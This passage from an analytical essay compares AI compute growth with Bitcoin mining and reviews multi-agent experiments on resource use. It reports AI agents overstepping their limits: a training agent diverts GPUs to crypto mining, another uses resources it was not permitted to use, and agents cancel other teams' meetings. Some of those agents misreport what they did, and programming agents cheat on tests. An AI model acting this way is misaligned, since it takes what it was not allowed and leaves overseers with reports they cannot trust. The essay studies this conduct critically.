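AI has no rule that makes each calculation earn less as the total number rises. The closest equivalent is that a model loses customers when a rival releases a better one, so developers have to keep training new models, much as miners have to keep replacing old chips. Shortages also slow the growth of AI computing power. The IEA describes a scramble for electricity, grid connections and chips, and expects memory for AI chips to stay scarce until at least the end of 2027. But a shortage gives suppliers a reason to expand, whereas mining's difficulty adjustment is permanent.

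Investors' expectations affect AI much as the coin price affects mining. The build-out has become too expensive for technology companies to finance from their own funds, so the IEA expects its pace to depend on what investors think it will earn. Fitzgerald quotes Google as saying that about 65% of its recent infrastructure spending went on servers and networking equipment, which usually last six years, and the rest on data centres. If the four companies' $730 billion for 2026 is split the same way, and the data centres last 20 years, the companies need about $92 billion a year just to recover the purchase price. Nobody yet knows whether AI customers will cover this for as long as the equipment lasts.

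### How much of the effort cancels out

Rival miners' extra work almost entirely cancels out, apart from making the ledger safer. AI developers' work partly cancels out when several of them run similar experiments and keep the results secret. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI used about half of its computing power in 2025 for research and training and the other half for serving users. If five developers of equal size split their computing this way and all did the same research, having only one of them do it would save four-fifths of the research half, or 40% of their combined computing power.

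By Epoch AI's estimates, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Anthropic, Meta Superintelligence Labs and SpaceXAI together had computing power equal to about 6.1 million Nvidia H100 chips at the end of 2025. Epoch AI separately estimated the world's operating total at about 16 million. If all five developers divided their computing power as OpenAI did, duplicated research would have used about 15% of the world's AI computing power. The real figure is probably lower because their research programmes differ, though a developer with no rivals might also have chosen to do less research.

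The small number of companies might limit wasteful competition. Epoch AI estimates that Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle owned 71% of AI computing power at the end of 2025, up from 63% in early 2024, and that Google alone holds roughly a quarter. Unlike in mining, nobody can enter this market with one machine. In the mining model, five equal competitors would together spend only 80% of the value of a fixed prize.

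That result depends on shares being proportional to spending. Economists model other cases by making each competitor's share, or chance of winning, proportional to its spending raised to a power r. Total spending by n equal competitors on a fixed prize is then r(n − 1)/n of the prize's value, as long as this fraction doesn't exceed 1. With five competitors, increasing r from 1 to 1.25 raises total spending from 80% to 100% of the prize's value. If the biggest spender always takes everything, even two equal competitors will together spend, on average, as much as the prize is worth.

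It is uncertain where AI lies on this scale. *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models* (Kaplan et al., 2020) found that ten times as much computing reduced a language model's prediction error by only about 11%, which by itself suggests that heavy spending brings little advantage. But customers can switch to a slightly better model, and one developer can sell its model to everyone, so a small lead could win much of the market. Even without free entry, a few AI companies could spend as much as the prize is worth if coming second is bad enough.

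### Races that use up caution

Formal models of AI races are mostly about how much safety developers give up, not how many chips they buy. In *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2016), each team has a capability level and chooses a safety level s between 0 and 1. The team with the highest capability minus safety finishes first. Its AI is safe with probability s, and otherwise it causes a disaster and everyone gets nothing. Winning safely is worth 1 to a team, and a rival's safe win is worth 1 − e, where e measures the enmity between the teams.

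Suppose the teams know each other's capabilities and the leader is ahead by Δ. The second team can overtake only by choosing a safety level more than Δ below the leader's level, s. Its expected payoff is then a little less than s − Δ, compared with (1 − e)s if it lets the leader win, where e is the enmity between the teams. Overtaking isn't worthwhile if s is at most Δ/e, so the leader sets s to Δ/e, or to full safety if Δ/e is above 1. With a lead of 0.2 and enmity of 0.5, s is 0.4, and the chance of disaster is 60%.

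When no team has a lead, s falls to zero. The teams then compete away the entire prize, as miners do under free entry, but they give up safety instead of money. Armstrong and colleagues also find that the danger can increase when there are more teams, or when the teams know more about each other's progress.

Han, Pereira, Santos and Lenaerts (2020), in *To Regulate or Not*, study a race in which developers copy whatever seems to earn the most instead of planning ahead. Reckless developers work s times as fast as careful ones (s now stands for speed) but have a probability p of a disaster that wipes out their gains. If the final prize is much larger than what developers earn along the way, they are better off all being careful than all being reckless when p is above 1 − 1/s. But recklessness still spreads unless p is above 1 − 1/(3s), because a reckless developer takes the whole prize from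 a careful one. If recklessness makes development 1.5 times as fast, these thresholds are 33% and 78%. Between them, selection favors recklessness even though everyone would do better if all were careful.

Both models assume a fixed prize that goes to whoever finishes first, so they have the same weakness as the mining model. An AI company can make money in second place, and being careful may help it win customers. The models fit a race for a single decisive breakthrough, if one exists, better than they fit the market for cloud computing.

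### Mining sites that become AI sites

The Cambridge Centre's preliminary 2026 survey suggests that more miners may follow the roughly 10% who have already moved some power to AI. Of the rest, more than 40% were definitely exploring the move and only 10% were definitely not exploring it, TheEnergyMag reports. Alexander Neumueller, who presented the results, warned that "intent to look into it is not commitment to deploy". Respondents named capital cost as the largest obstacle.

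Miners are interested in hosting AI computers because it brings in more income than mining. At the record-low mining income of 6 December 2026, one megawatt of the newer Bitmain machines would earn about $515,000 a year. Electricity at five cents a kilowatt-hour would cost $438,000, leaving $77,000 for the machines and everything else. In February 2025 the mining company Core Scientific said its contracts to host the AI cloud company CoreWeave covered about 590 megawatts and were worth about $10.2 billion over 12 years. That is about $1.4 million a year per megawatt, and the tenant also pays for the electricity, though the miner has to provide a much better building.

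A miner's grid connection can be reused for AI computing, but only at some sites. Mining machines can stop whenever electricity gets expensive, so miners often chose sites where power was cheap but unreliable. An AI tenant usually wants steady power and fast fibre connections, and lenders want a tenant who is sure to pay the rent.

Even so, a company that secured a good grid connection in 2019 to mine bitcoin can now use it for a purpose almost unrelated to mining. In Tarsney's terms, the company has gained power without having to seek it, because a narrow plan to earn coins was enough. The connection is better evidence for acquisition without power-seeking than mining's electricity use, because it lasts.

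The evidence will be harder to interpret from now on. Anyone who applies for a grid connection today knows that it has other uses, and may want it for that reason. The IEA notes that data centres often start with larger connections than they need. Their owners may expect to fill the buildings later, or want to hold the capacity before somebody else does.

### Executives and governments who want power

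AI data centres are also more flexible than mining machines. The same chips can train a language model, run one for customers or help design drugs. A company that accumulates these chips therefore gains the kind of general-purpose resource that power-seeking agents are expected to seek.

Some of the people involved also talk openly about power. In the Washington Examiner's *Zuckerberg announces $1 billion data center fund*, Zuckerberg argues that spreading superintelligence widely would keep a few companies and governments from gaining too much power, and worries about the balance of power if other labs lead. This argument also gives Meta a reason to be among the leaders. The White House's *America's AI Action Plan* (2025) more directly describes a race for "global dominance" in AI.

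Governments can also act on such aims by restricting chip sales, which no miner can do. Since October 2022 the United States has limited which advanced chips companies may sell to China. About 72% of the world's AI computing power has gone to the United States since 2022 and about 10% to China (Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart 2026, *The Epoch Brief*). The restrictions are probably one reason for the gap, though the biggest buyers are American companies that would have built much of their capacity at home anyway.

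OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, has set a target for total capacity. In *Abundant Intelligence*, a blog post of September 2025, he wrote that he wanted a factory able to produce a gigawatt of AI infrastructure every week. A year's output would use about 456 terawatt-hours annually if it ran continuously, nearly as much as all data centres used in 2025. No miner has a reason to want the whole mining network to grow like that. The claim that nobody aims at the total is therefore much weaker for AI than for mining, although nobody controls the total in either case.

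Ambition and competition are hard to separate here because each company cites its rivals as its reason to hurry. If its rivals credibly stopped, a company that only feared falling behind would slow down, while one that wanted computing power for its own plans would keep buying. No group of major rivals has yet stopped for long enough to test this.

### Whether one company can hold back

Individual companies have stopped briefly. OpenAI paused training and evaluation of its most capable models from 20 September to 1 October 2026, after a research model gained limited internet access. In *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026), OpenAI says that it introduced new controls and that its stricter requirements are slowing releases. OpenAI also dropped the planned October release of GPT-6.1 Astra. Its safety chief, Saachi Jain, said the model fell short of the company's standards in alignment tests (Reuters,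 *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports*, 2026).

OpenAI accepted a delay and was still among the leaders afterwards, so competition does not force a leading company to use every model it can build as soon as it can. "Gradual Disempowerment," by Kulveit and colleagues, develops the view that institutions which insist on caution lose out to those that don't. OpenAI's experience counts against the strongest version of that view.

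But the delay lasted only 11 days. Epoch AI reports that OpenAI has committed about $50 billion to computing in 2026, which works out to about $1.5 billion for 11 days. If half of that was for research and training, as in 2025, the pause idled at most about $750 million worth of computing, and less if staff could use the chips for other work. A rival whose computing power triples every year would gain about 3% in 11 days and 200% in a year, so a company that can withstand an 11-day pause may be unable to withstand a year-long one. OpenAI also released a successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, in November.

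OpenAI's rivals kept going during its pause. By 11 November, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 had set a record on Epoch AI's index of model capabilities, as Bogaart and colleagues report. According to Fitzgerald's comparison of spending plans, Google kept its 2026 figure unchanged in October and Meta raised the lower end of its range. Microsoft cut its plan by $5 billion, but only because suppliers were late. One company's pause therefore didn't lead the others to stop. They had planned most of this long before, so it isn't evidence that they sped up because OpenAI had paused.

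Neither the pause nor the shelved model required OpenAI to give up any chips. If OpenAI had given some up, somebody else would probably have used them. SpaceX expanded its own data centres rapidly and now rents some of the capacity to outside customers, including its competitors Anthropic and Google. In this way AI computing resembles mining, where a machine keeps mining after it changes owners. One company's caution can make its own models safer, but it does little to reduce the total computing power in use while other buyers are waiting.

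Reducing the total would take an agreement among the main buyers, or limits on chips or electricity. That may be easier to arrange than in mining, because five companies own most of the computing power, and a large data centre is harder to hide than a shed of mining machines. But each of the five would have more to gain by breaking the agreement than any single miner, especially if it believed that whoever got ahead would stay ahead.

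## Whether groups of AI agents take resources that no member seeks

AI agents, here meaning language models that take actions as well as write text, are easier to experiment on than Bitcoin, whose history nobody can rerun with different miners. Researchers can put several copies of a model in one situation, change the model or the situation, and measure how much of a resource the group takes.

### Groups that share a renewable resource

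Piatti, Jin and colleagues (2024), in *Cooperate or Collapse*, had five copies of a model fish a lake that holds up to 100 tons of fish. Each month the agents decide privately how much to catch, learn what the others caught, and talk. The remaining fish then double, up to the limit, but if the stock falls below five tons it never recovers. If the agents together catch 50 tons a month, the lake always refills, and each has 120 tons after a year. If they empty it in the first month, each gets 20.

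The researchers worded the instructions to avoid encouraging greed or cooperation. Two other scenarios, about sheep and water pollution, used the same arithmetic. Most of the 15 models ruined the resource within about two months on average. The best, GPT-4o, kept it going for the full year in 53% of runs. Plain greed is a poor explanation, since the agents ended up with far less than they could have had. They seem not to have foreseen the effect of their combined catch, and they sustained the resource significantly longer when the prompt pointed out what would happen if everyone took too much.

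Newer models are better at preserving a shared resource. *Bosses, Kings, and the Commons* (2026) reports a similar experiment in which agents with equal power kept a shared pool going for all 12 rounds with every model except o4-mini. When one agent had power over the others, the result depended mostly on that agent. Across six models, the more the leader took, the sooner the pool collapsed (a correlation of −0.93). In these groups, one member's own choices do explain the total taken.

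Bracale Syrnikov, Pierucci and colleagues (2026), in *Draining the Energy Commons*, studied groups with no leader and no discussion. Four copies of a model act as households that produce electricity by day and need it at night. Each household has a battery. Together they need 11 kilowatt-hours more per round than they produce, and they can draw the difference from a shared reserve. Each agent's prompt contains an instruction to keep its own supply going and a note that heavy use can shrink the reserve for everyone, but no instruction to protect the reserve.

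In the main comparison, the researchers changed only how fast the reserve renews. They measured how far the reserve fell, on average, below the level at which it renews fastest, on a scale from 0 (no shortfall) to 1 (always empty).

| Most the reserve can renew per round | GPT-5.4-mini | Gemini-3.1-flash-lite | Grok-4.3 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 13.75 kWh | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 11 kWh | 0 | 0.005 | 0 |
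| 10 kWh | 0.132 | 0.241 | 0.355 |
| 9.17 kWh | 0.394 | 0.455 | 0.576 |

At the slowest renewal rate, the agents nearly emptied the reserve in 29 of 30 runs, although they could have saved it by switching off some of their less urgent demand. All three models did badly once renewal fell below demand, so the situation seems to matter more than the choice of model.

But the table shows the state of the reserve, not how much the agents took. In the first half of the slowest-renewal runs, they asked for about 1.21 times the maximum renewal, or roughly 11 kilowatt-hours a round, which is what they needed. Agents that covered their needs every night and ignored the reserve would produce much the same pattern. The agents didn't cut back, but scarcity doesn't seem to have made them take more.

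The experiment also differs from mining because the agents were shortsighted even by selfish standards, whereas a miner who buys another machine is usually right to expect a profit from it. Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues calculated that agents caring only about their own supply would have preserved the reserve if they had given the future enough weight. More reasoning effort cut Gemini's shortfall from 0.455 to 0.102 but made no clear difference to GPT or Grok.

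### Crowding and alliances

Poor coordination can also leave a resource unused. Ezaki, Imura and Nishinari (2026), in *Groups of AI agents underuse resources despite shared evidence of increased capacity*, gave 16 agents one job each and a choice of two servers. The larger server could finish six jobs per round and the smaller one two. In one test, nine jobs remained in the last round, and the agents had just learned that the larger server was working again after a failure. In all 24 runs where Claude Haiku 5.5 agents also knew the recovery would last, all nine remaining agents chose the larger server, so three jobs missed the deadline while the smaller server went unused.

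Any one of those agents would have been certain to finish its job if it had chosen the smaller server, instead of having a two-in-three chance. But identical agents with identical information tended to make the same choice. All five models in the study left some capacity unused. With two of them, giving each agent a different number, without instructions for using it, spread the requests out and got more jobs done. The result shows that an uncoordinated group doesn't always take too much, although these agents had only one job each and so couldn't gain from extra capacity.

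In *Increasing intelligence in AI agents can worsen collective outcomes*, Johnson (2026) had seven small language models repeatedly decide whether to try to use a resource with a limited number of places, and varied both the type of agents and the number of places. When there were places for fewer than about half of the agents, a mixed group that learned from its results overloaded the resource more often than a group of simple, identical agents did. When places were plentiful, the mixed group almost never overloaded it.

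The comparison is a little unfair to the mixed group, because the simple agents tried for a place with exactly the probability that matched the number of places available. The models were also tiny by current standards, and outside code turned their predictions into decisions. Still, the experiment suggests that the same change of agents can raise overuse in one situation and lower it in another.

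Agents that compete for a resource can also help each other get it. *Emergent Risks in Generative Multi-Agent Systems* (Huang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) describes three agents, A, B and C, that queue for one graphics chip. Each has a job with a six-hour stage and a four-hour stage, but only 20 hours are cheap. An agent that finishes a stage can move another agent to the front of the queue. In four of six trials, A used this power to put C ahead of B, with "Creating an ally" as the reason recorded in one log, and C often returned the favour.

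When the favour was free, A and C tended to finish both stages while B didn't finish its job. An $80 fee made the alliance short-lived and this outcome less common, so changing the incentives worked without changing the agents, though there were very few trials. But the number of cheap hours was fixed, so the experiment shows who got them, not whether the group used more. The alliance also wasn't wasteful. In the original order, the three first stages would have taken 18 hours, leaving two hours, which is too few for a second stage, so nobody could have afforded to finish.

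The alliance also isn't a case of a group taking something that no member sought, because A and C sought it quite deliberately.

### What single agents take

Showing that being in a group makes agents take more requires knowing what they take alone. *ClashBench* (Xie, Li et al., 2026) gave single agents a task that needed something another task was already using, such as disk space or a meeting room. Across 17 models and 268 such cases, the agent finished its task and the other task failed in 44.5% of runs. One agent, asked to book a room for eight, cancelled another team's regular meeting and reported only that it had made the booking. In 31.9% of these takeovers, the agent's final message mentioned neither the conflict nor what it had done about it.

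Xie and colleagues don't treat this as evidence of a lasting power-seeking aim. That seems right, because the agents took one thing for one job, like the firm that buys a transformer to run next month's machines. They also designed every case to contain a conflict, so 44.5% isn't an estimate of how often agents do this in ordinary use.

An incident during the training of a model called ROME looks more like acquisition for later use. According to *Let It Flow* (2025), security alerts led the developers to find that the agent had diverted some of their graphics chips to cryptocurrency mining. The agent had not been told to do this, and none of its tasks required it. Cryptocurrency is useful for almost any purpose, so the incident fits Omohundro's prediction about resource-seeking better than the meeting room does.

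However, the developers don't say how much the agent mined or give evidence that it had a use for the money. They describe such behaviour as a side effect of training an agent to use tools by trial and error. An agent trying out commands could have started mining without any plan for the coins. Knowing whether it tried to keep or spend them would help show whether it had a plan.

*Shortcuts and Boundaries* (2026) describes a more controlled comparison. In one task, training a model for reward increased the amount of genuine work it did, both when it had permission to use extra resources and when it didn't. When it didn't, part of the increase came from using them anyway. The training rewarded only the work, but taking the resources helped the model do more of it.

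### Competition and bad company

Two other experiments do not measure resource-taking, though people may cite them as if they did. In *Moloch's Bargain*, El and Zou (2025) trained two small models, Qwen and Llama, to win customers, votes and attention. A model wrote competing sales pitches, campaign messages or social media posts, a simulated audience picked its favorite, and the researchers trained the model on the winners. In one version, they also trained it to predict the audience's comments.

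After this second kind of training, Llama's sales pitches beat those of the untrained model about 56% of the time, and the share of pitches that misrepresented the product rose from 2.28% to 2.60%. Qwen's social media posts won about 57.5% of the time, and the share containing disinformation rose from 1.66% to 4.79%. Harmful content increased in 18 of the 20 comparisons, although the models had instructions to be truthful. The exceptions were Llama's social media posts, which contained less disinformation after either kind of training.

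The abstract pairs a 6.3% gain in sales with a 14% rise in deception, but these figures come from different training methods. When the figures come from the same method, the effect is smaller for sales and large for Qwen's posts. Nobody asked the models to deceive anyone, so this is some evidence that selecting for success can produce conduct that no one chose. The results don't show whether such models would use more electricity or computing power.

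El and Zou's experiment changed the models through training. *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026) instead varied what the agents could see, without changing the models. The agents had to solve programming problems that included one faulty test, which correct code would fail. The rules forbade writing code just to pass that test. Of the agents running gpt-5.6-luna, 7% cheated when they worked alone, and 94% cheated when they saw a teammate's cheat marked as accepted in a shared record.

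Cheating also spread through networks of 256 agents, where 44% of those with a cheating neighbour cheated, compared with 2% of the rest. But when these agents moved on to a second problem, none of them cheated. Cheating depended at least as much on the choice of model as on the other agents around it. Claude Opus 5.5 never cheated, and in all 84 cases where it could see an accepted cheat, it reported the faulty test.

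Testing agents one at a time would therefore have missed most of the cheating by gpt-5.6-luna. If taking spare computing power spread in the same way, a group could use far more of it than its members would if each worked alone. That is a reasonable guess, but Vaid planted the first cheat in most of the experiments and studied only programming problems.

### What access to cryptocurrency adds

Unlike a meeting room, money in a cryptocurrency wallet can be saved and spent on whatever an agent needs next. *Giving AI Agents Access to Cryptocurrency and Smart Contracts* (Marino and Juels, 2025) treats acquiring cryptocurrency as almost the same as acquiring resources, because an agent can easily exchange coins for goods and services, including computing power.

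A bank account would also let an agent save, but a bank can identify its customer, refuse a payment or freeze the account. On a blockchain, no single authority can normally stop or reverse a payment, and owners appear only under pseudonyms. Smart contracts, programs that run on the blockchain, can pay automatically when someone meets the contract's conditions, so buyer and seller don't need to trust each other. An agent could therefore keep earning and spending after people had noticed a problem, and its suppliers might not realise they were dealing with software.

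Marino and Juels mention an agent called Terminal of Truths. People gave it a wallet containing a joke currency, which it began to promote, and its holdings rose to more than $1 million. The case shows how quickly an agent can acquire a general-purpose resource. The agent didn't escape human control, though, since people gave it the wallet and the coins were valuable only because other people wanted them.

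AI agents can also enter Bitcoin mining freely, because the rules don't distinguish between people and software. A mining agent would still need machines and electricity. ROME was using its developers', and whoever pays for these usually notices the bill.

Marino and Juels present an argument rather than experimental results, and they acknowledge its weak points. Exchanges that convert coins into ordinary money can check identities, and the issuers of the main dollar-backed tokens can freeze them. They recommend testing agents before giving them a wallet, limiting their spending, monitoring their accounts, and perhaps requiring a person's approval for unusual payments. A wallet removes some practical obstacles to accumulating money, but it doesn't give an agent a reason to do so.

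### Swapping the agents, then the incentives

An experiment could test whether agents' goals drive acquisition or competition is enough. Researchers would have a group share a resource under fixed rules and measure the total it uses, then repeat the measurement with very different agents under the same rules. Next, they would bring back the original agents, change how much they gain by taking the resource, and measure the total again. If competition is enough, changing the incentives should affect the total much more than changing the agents does, and if goals drive acquisition, the reverse should hold.

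The agents have to differ in what they want, because replacing one group of profit-seekers with another proves little. In the mining model, suppose each miner values a dollar of any other miner's profit as much as w dollars of its own. Total spending is then

cH = (1 − w) × R(n − 1)/n

With w = 0, this is the original formula. With w = 0.5, a thousand miners competing for $27 million a day would spend about $13.5 million, the same as selfish miners would spend if the reward were halved. So even in a model that people use to show the power of incentives, the choice of agents can matter as much as the incentives, at least as long as nobody else can join.

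In an early swap of agents, Gode and Sunder replaced human traders with random ones, but they measured how efficiently the market worked, not how much of a resource it used. Each of the newer studies covers part of the test.

| Study | Change of agents | Change of incentives or setting | Measures resource-taking? |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Piatti and colleagues | 15 models, and a greedy newcomer | Communication | Yes |
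| *Bosses, Kings, and the Commons* | Several models | Equal or unequal power | Yes |
| Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues | Three models | Speed of renewal | Yes |
| Ezaki and colleagues | Five models | Information | Yes |
| Johnson | Simple or mixed, with or without learning | Number of places | Yes, as attempts to get a place |
| Huang and colleagues | None | A fee | Yes, but the supply of cheap hours is fixed |
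| Xie and colleagues | 17 models | Instructions | Yes, by single agents |
| *Shortcuts and Boundaries* | Before and after training | Permission | Yes, by a single agent |
| El and Zou | Before and after training | Type of audience | No |
| Vaid | Several models | Records and warnings | No |

The energy experiment probably comes closest, because it varied both the model and the scarcity. But all its agents had the same goal, and slower renewal changes how much the group can take without depleting the resource more directly than what each agent gains by taking. The greedy newcomer in the fishing experiment is a better example of changing a goal. Piatti and colleagues told one new agent to maximise its own profit and ignore the others' welfare, then added it to an established group of four GPT-4o agents. With the newcomer, the resource lasted the full year in 33% of runs, compared with 53% in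 the ordinary groups.

None of these studies varies both the agents' goals and their payoffs and measures the total taken. The energy experiment could do so with a few changes. One group of agents could try to secure their own individual supplies, another the supply of the whole group, and a third could try to store as much energy as possible for unspecified future needs. Each group would get free electricity in some runs and pay per kilowatt-hour in others. The agents would also need to be able to take more than they can use at once, or the experiment couldn't detect accumulation.

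The result might not clearly support either view. Johnson's agents had opposite effects in scarcity and abundance, so whether agents or incentives are responsible may depend on the starting conditions. Training also blurs the distinction, because the incentives in one month shape the dispositions of the next month's agents. A short experiment with fixed models would miss this effect, which may be the main way competition matters in the long run.

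### Training agents or changing the rules

People who think the problem lies in the agents want to train each one to take less, or to care about how it affects others. This may work, since Claude Opus 5.5's refusal to cheat suggests that training can make an agent resist the influence of its surroundings, though Vaid didn't test which part of the training was responsible. Not every agent may need this training. *You Only Align Once* (2026) explores spreading cooperation through a group from a few "seed" agents. In one of its scenarios, two teams share 80 gigabytes of chip memory, and if one takes 60, the other can't load its model.

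Such restraint is hard to sustain if outsiders can join. The thousand considerate miners in the example spend only half of the reward, so each unit of hash rate earns about twice what it costs. That return would attract selfish newcomers until total spending rose to almost the full $27 million. By then the considerate miners would prefer to quit, and their restraint would have changed who mined but not how much was spent. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) similarly warns that when agents from different organisations share a resource, those that respect it lose out to those that don't.

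Pierucci, Galisai and colleagues (2026), in *Institutional AI*, put more weight on changing the rules. They argue that "a collective of safe agents is not a safe collective by default", because agents that behave well alone can still produce a harmful outcome together. They propose a map of who may do what, what monitors can observe, and which actions bring rewards or penalties. They want following the rules to be an agent's best choice even if training has left it with other goals.

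The mining model supports this for agents that want money. If a charge doubles the cost of running a unit of hash rate and the reward stays the same, the total hash rate halves, whoever the miners are. The $80 fee on favours worked similarly. Huang and colleagues found that warning agents to behave fairly was often not enough. On a much larger scale, Ethereum's switch to proof of stake changed the rules and worked without changing what anyone wanted.

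But a charge affects only agents that can't avoid it, and someone has to collect it. ROME was already acting outside its developers' intended limits when it mined coins, so charging for permitted actions wouldn't have helped unless someone also enforced those limits. A fine also deters only agents that value what it takes away. This is a problem for Pierucci and colleagues, who argue that capable models may develop hidden goals and disregard rules that get in the way. It is hard to set an effective penalty for an agent whose goals are unknown. They also haven't shown that their scheme reduces resource use, and their companion paper applies it to agents that might collude on prices.

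Vaid's experiments are the best evidence here that both remedies are needed, although they are about cheating rather than resource acquisition. When a cheat in the record had no label, 20% of the other agents still cheated after an honest agent warned them. When the record marked the same cheat as accepted, 82% cheated despite the warning. Honest agents therefore helped much less once the automatic check had approved a cheat. Better enforcement wasn't enough either. An AI reviewer rejected all but one of 172 cheats, but 59 of the 172 agents who saw the rejected code still cheated.

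Xie and colleagues reach a similar conclusion about single agents. Telling an agent not to affect existing tasks reduced takeovers but didn't end them, so they also recommend limiting what agents can stop and keeping tasks separate. However, an agent that can't stop other programs can't fix a broken one. Monitoring every agent and retraining every model costs more than setting these limits, and a company that does both may lose business to one that does neither.

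How to divide the effort depends largely on who can join. A company that runs only its own agents in its own data centre can retrain all of them and keep out agents that would undo the effect of retraining. Nobody can do that on an open network such as Bitcoin, so control there has to come mostly from the reward, the price of electricity and legal limits.
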